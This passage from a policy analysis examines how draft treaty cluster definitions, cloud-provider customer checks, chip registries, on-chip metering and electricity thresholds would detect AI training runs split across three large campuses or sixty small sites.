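- They are "networked to perform workloads together".

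The last condition counts machines by their use and sets no limit on distance or link speed. Two servers on different continents that exchange updates once an hour would form one cluster while they train the same model. The bandwidth condition explicitly adds up all the links between servers, whereas the 2023 executive order left open whether to do so.

The wording is still ambiguous. It covers "any set of AI chips or networked cluster", which read literally would include seventeen unconnected H100s in seventeen cities. The article on registration suggests a narrower meaning, since it lets owners keep small stocks of chips elsewhere as long as they don't combine or network them. That article also restates the threshold as speed alone, but it refers back to the full definition, so memory presumably counts too.

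Scher and colleagues included memory to prevent banned training runs spread over many small sets of chips. Avesani and colleagues estimate that each site in a data-parallel run would need 800 to 2,000 GB of memory for a model with 100 billion parameters, so the limit falls within that range. Rahman, of MIRI, argued in May 2026 that speed thresholds alone are not enough and recommended a memory threshold for registering clusters.

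The draft easily covers both examples. Each of the three campuses is equivalent to about 61,000 H100s and each of the sixty sites to about 2,000, so every site qualifies by itself. In a joint run, all the sites also form one larger cluster. The register would list locations, chip types, quantities, serial numbers and links, and would be updated at least every 90 days. It would show officials that the three campuses are connected, which reports under the executive order might not have done.

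Counting by use changes the result only for much smaller machines. Each of INTELLECT-1's 14 machines had eight H100s, half the threshold, but together they had 112, seven times the threshold. In Covenant-72B, a single participant's eight B200 GPUs were already over the threshold. Its participants shared updates only through cloud storage, so it is arguable whether they were "networked", but they were clearly performing a workload together.

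In a volunteer project, nobody may be able to report the cluster. Each participant can count their own chips but may not know how many others have joined, and the total can rise above and fall below the threshold within a day.

### How many installations so low a threshold would cover

The threshold of 16 follows from the treaty's limits on training. Using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. The 16 chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, and Scher and colleagues note that very few individuals own that many.

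Many organisations do exceed the computing speed limit, though. Three standard H100 servers in one building are enough, as is one server with eight B200s. Four of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs are just over the limit.

A rough estimate of the number of small installations has to start from guesses. If the world's AI chips add up to 20 million H100-equivalents, and 2% of them are in small installations averaging 40 each, there are 10,000 such installations. If the share is 5% and the average is 20, there are 50,000. Most would belong to universities, hospitals, banks and start-ups. By comparison, international inspectors monitor just over 700 declared nuclear facilities, and the Commerce Department expected at most 15 companies to exceed its reporting thresholds.

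Scher and colleagues think sites with 10,000 chips would probably be easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and concede that those with fewer than 100 would be hard to find. They suggest moving small clusters into larger monitored data centres, where the owners could still use them remotely. A hospital that keeps patient records on its own machines would find this a serious intrusion. Owners of covered clusters would also have to give at least 14 days' notice and get approval before moving chips, and broken chips would still count until officials certified their destruction.

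The threshold might also have to fall. The number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability has dropped about threefold a year. If that continues, in three years less than one H100 could do the training that takes 16 today. The draft treaty would restrict AI research partly to stop this trend.

A reporting rule could count machines by use and keep a high threshold. If all the machines in one training run counted as a cluster, and the reporting duty began at 10^20 OP/s, the three campuses would form one reportable cluster and the sixty sites another. No university laboratory would come near the threshold. But the rule would apply only once someone had planned a joint run, so officials would lose the early notice they get from reports on new hardware. If the sites had different owners, perhaps only the developer directing the run would know all of them. The developer would then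 have to file the report, as under a model-level rule, and the report would no longer be an independent check.

### Customers and their providers

Compute providers can report what they have rented out without relying on what the customer tells them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that each provider add up the chip-hours it bills to a customer and convert them into operations. It suggests an initial threshold at the level of GPT-4's training compute, usually estimated at about 2 × 10^25 operations.

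The provider would receive warnings as a customer approached the threshold, for example at 50% and 80%. It would then identify the company, its directors and anyone who owns at least 25% of it, check these details against official registers, and ask what the computing is for. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. Providers would report to the government any customer who matched a high-risk profile, whereas SB 1047 required customer checks but no such report. The scheme has no cluster test, so it does not matter where the chips are or how they are linked.

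The key factor is how many providers share the work. The table shows what each would record during a run of 10^26 operations if they split the work equally.

| | Operations per provider | Share of a 2 × 10^25 threshold | Checks required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three campuses, one provider | 10^26 | 500% | yes |
| Three campuses, three providers | 3.3 × 10^25 | 167% | yes |
| Sixty sites, one provider | 10^26 | 500% | yes |
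| Sixty sites, sixty providers | 1.7 × 10^24 | 8% | no |

Kryś and colleagues warn that low-communication training makes it more feasible to divide a run among several providers, so that the developer looks like a small customer to each one. They think a provider might notice such a run from the amount of data its machines exchange and the addresses involved, but they expect this to be hard unless providers share information. They also think work on customer checks and monitoring is moving too slowly given the risk.

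Providers meter the data entering and leaving their clusters, and *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests using these records to judge whether outside machines took part in a run. With Streaming DiLoCo, each of the sixty sites would send about 17,000 GB a day. But a video service or a large backup can produce just as much traffic, so one provider's records would justify questioning the customer but would be weak evidence that outside machines took part.

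### Sharing information between providers

Providers are competitors, and US antitrust law may limit what they can tell one another about their customers. Egan and Heim note that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have said a well-designed scheme for sharing information on cyber threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Egan and Heim want similar guidance for computing, or a statute that protects providers who share.

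They also suggest a cryptographic technique called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names that appear on both their customer lists without revealing the others. It could show that the same customer rents from several providers. Someone would still have to add up the customer's use, and the companies would need a common identifier, such as a tax number, that also linked subsidiaries to their parent.

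The harder choice is how small a customer to include. At an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour, a customer renting one of the sixty sites would pay about $1.1 million a month. To detect the whole run, providers would have to share records on every customer of that size, many of whom would be ordinary businesses. A higher cut-off would protect those businesses' privacy and still detect a run at the three campuses, where each provider's bill would be thirty times as large.

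Even without sharing, the scheme could cover more customers than its authors expected. They predicted that nearly all customers would be far below or far above the threshold, but billing records don't distinguish training from running finished models. A company that runs a chatbot on 1,000 Rubin GPUs at 40% utilisation would reach 2 × 10^25 operations in about five months if its total never reset. According to Egan and Heim, developers also use two to four times as much computing on the whole project as on the final training run.

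*Governing Through the Cloud* says a provider can refine the count by applying an assumed utilisation rate to the chip-hours, or by measuring activity through on-chip counters, memory traffic and power use. Either method gives an upper limit for any single training run, because the customer may have split the computing among several projects. Software can help identify the type of work, but the paper cautions that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

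These checks don't require access to the customer's code or data, but they involve the home addresses and identity numbers of owners and senior staff. Sending such details abroad may be unlawful. The EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for transferring personal data to the US. *Governing Through the Cloud* therefore proposes that when a foreign customer is based in an allied country, providers could report it to that country's government, which could then pass on some of the information.

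Both papers raise the possibility of extending the duties to companies that train models on their own hardware, like the owner of the three campuses, but such a company would be reporting on itself. The same concern arises when a provider has invested in the developer, since both gain from fast progress and could agree on a false report. *Governing Through the Cloud* calls for more outside scrutiny in these cases.

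Experience with banks suggests that enforcement matters as much as the threshold. US banks have had to report large cash transactions since the 1970s, but Egan and Heim recount that few complied until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Some customers also split their transactions to stay below the reporting limit, which is called structuring and is now a crime in the US. US institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022. A reporting scheme for computing should cost far less because it would involve far fewer customers, but the savings would shrink if providers had to share records on small customers.

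### Chips and their counters

A chip registry would give each advanced chip an identity and record who owns it from manufacture to destruction. Ansari rates registries as "near-term", meaning that they need engineering work but no fundamental research. Registries are practical partly because so few factories can make these chips. In 2023, there were fewer than two dozen worldwide.

For the three campuses, the registry would show one company holding 45,000 Rubin GPUs, with a combined speed of 1.8 × 10^20 OP/s. An official could compare this with the company's cluster reports and ask why it had declared no cluster. If one company owned the sixty sites, the registry would show 30,000 chips, and the official could ask the same question. If each site had a different owner, the registry would show sixty unremarkable entries of 500 chips each, with nothing to indicate that the sites worked together.

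A registry also can't be used to distinguish a cloud company's scattered servers from a cluster ready for a joint training run, so it is more useful for checking other reports than for defining a cluster. Manufacturers and dealers, who already keep sales records, would do most of the work, but every later sale or lease would also need an entry. If registration extended to single chips, it would cover purchases by individuals and small laboratories.

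The registry would also miss chips sold before it began. Scher and colleagues argue that governments can't ignore these chips even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They propose collecting several years of sales records from chip makers and server manufacturers, and offering compensation or cheap electricity to owners who come forward.

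The registry would show who owns a chip, but its record of the chip's location could be out of date. One remedy is for trusted servers to send the chip a coded request and time the response. The speed of light in fibre limits how far the signal can travel, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 km away by cable. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would be enough and cost less than $1 million over several years. The method could help show which country a chip is in, but probably not whether two chips share a building, so it would be of little use for a co-location test.

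On-chip metering would go further and count the operations each chip performs. The count would be the same whether the chips were at one site or sixty, and regulators could compare it with the developer's own figure. But a meter doesn't record which model the operations were for, so someone would still have to match the readings to a training run. For the sixty sites, they would need readings from every owner.

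Engineers have proposed several designs. One scatters thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, each with an allowance of operations that runs down with use. Ansari calculates that 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof case to monitor everything that enters or leaves the chip. The cheapest would adapt the performance counters already in H100s. But manufacturers designed these counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner determined to cheat.

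Ansari classifies metering as "requires R&D" because no working prototype exists. Leading chip companies would need an estimated 18 months to 4 years to develop it, and it would take another 4 years to get enough of the new chips into use. If work began now, metering could support a reporting rule between about 2032 and 2034.

It would also raise objections that an ordinary registry doesn't. Readings would show how busy a company's hardware is, which competitors would like to know. If chips must have their allowance renewed to keep working, whoever issues it can switch them off. Many governments would refuse to give another country that power over their data centres.

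### Electricity

Electricity is easier to measure than computing, and governments already use it to define data centres, though for other purposes. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centres and related infrastructure. It defines a data centre project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work, such as training or running models. The EU's energy-efficiency rules set a far lower threshold, requiring yearly reports from data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, except those used only for defence or civil protection.

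Epoch AI's design for a 10-gigawatt network implies about 2.7 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling. The table applies this figure to the two examples.

| | Power per site | Combined power | Sites above 100 megawatts | Sites above 500 kilowatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three campuses | 41 megawatts | 122 megawatts | none | three |
| Sixty sites | 1.4 megawatts | 81 megawatts | none | sixty |

Both definitions assess each site separately. The three campuses together would exceed the US threshold, but the order refers to a single facility. The order also counts only new load, so a company that installed AI chips in a data centre with enough existing power might add nothing to the total. Since qualifying projects get faster permits, companies have a reason to be above the threshold, whereas a reporting duty gives them a reason to stay below it.

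The EU's threshold would cover every site in both examples if the sites were in Europe, but only because it applies to data centres of all kinds, including those of banks and telephone companies. The reports include location, energy use and data traffic, but don't identify the customers or the models they train. The EU publishes only totals, which protects operators but prevents outsiders from finding a particular site.

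A threshold of 10 megawatts would cover each of the three campuses but none of the sixty sites. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide in 2023, only a minority of which contained AI chips. A regulator could manage that many, though the number will have grown since.

A fixed power threshold also allows faster clusters as chips become more efficient. At the power use per chip of xAI's Colossus, 100 megawatts supports about 67,000 chips, with a combined peak speed of 0.66 × 10^20 OP/s in 16-bit numbers if each is as fast as an H100. The same power supports about 37,000 Rubin GPUs with a combined speed of 1.5 × 10^20 OP/s. To keep covering clusters of a given speed, a regulator would have to lower the threshold with each generation of chips.

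Power readings can't show what the chips are doing. Ansari notes that climate models and molecular simulations can look much like AI training, and that no published study has measured how often power monitoring would mistake one for the other. Electricity data may be more useful for finding large sites that nobody has reported. According to Scher and colleagues, satellites can detect facilities with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents from their size, substations and waste heat, and inspectors could check whether a supposed aluminium smelter was really a data centre. Each of the three campuses is large enough to be detected this way, but the sixty sites, with power for about 500 chips each, are far too small.
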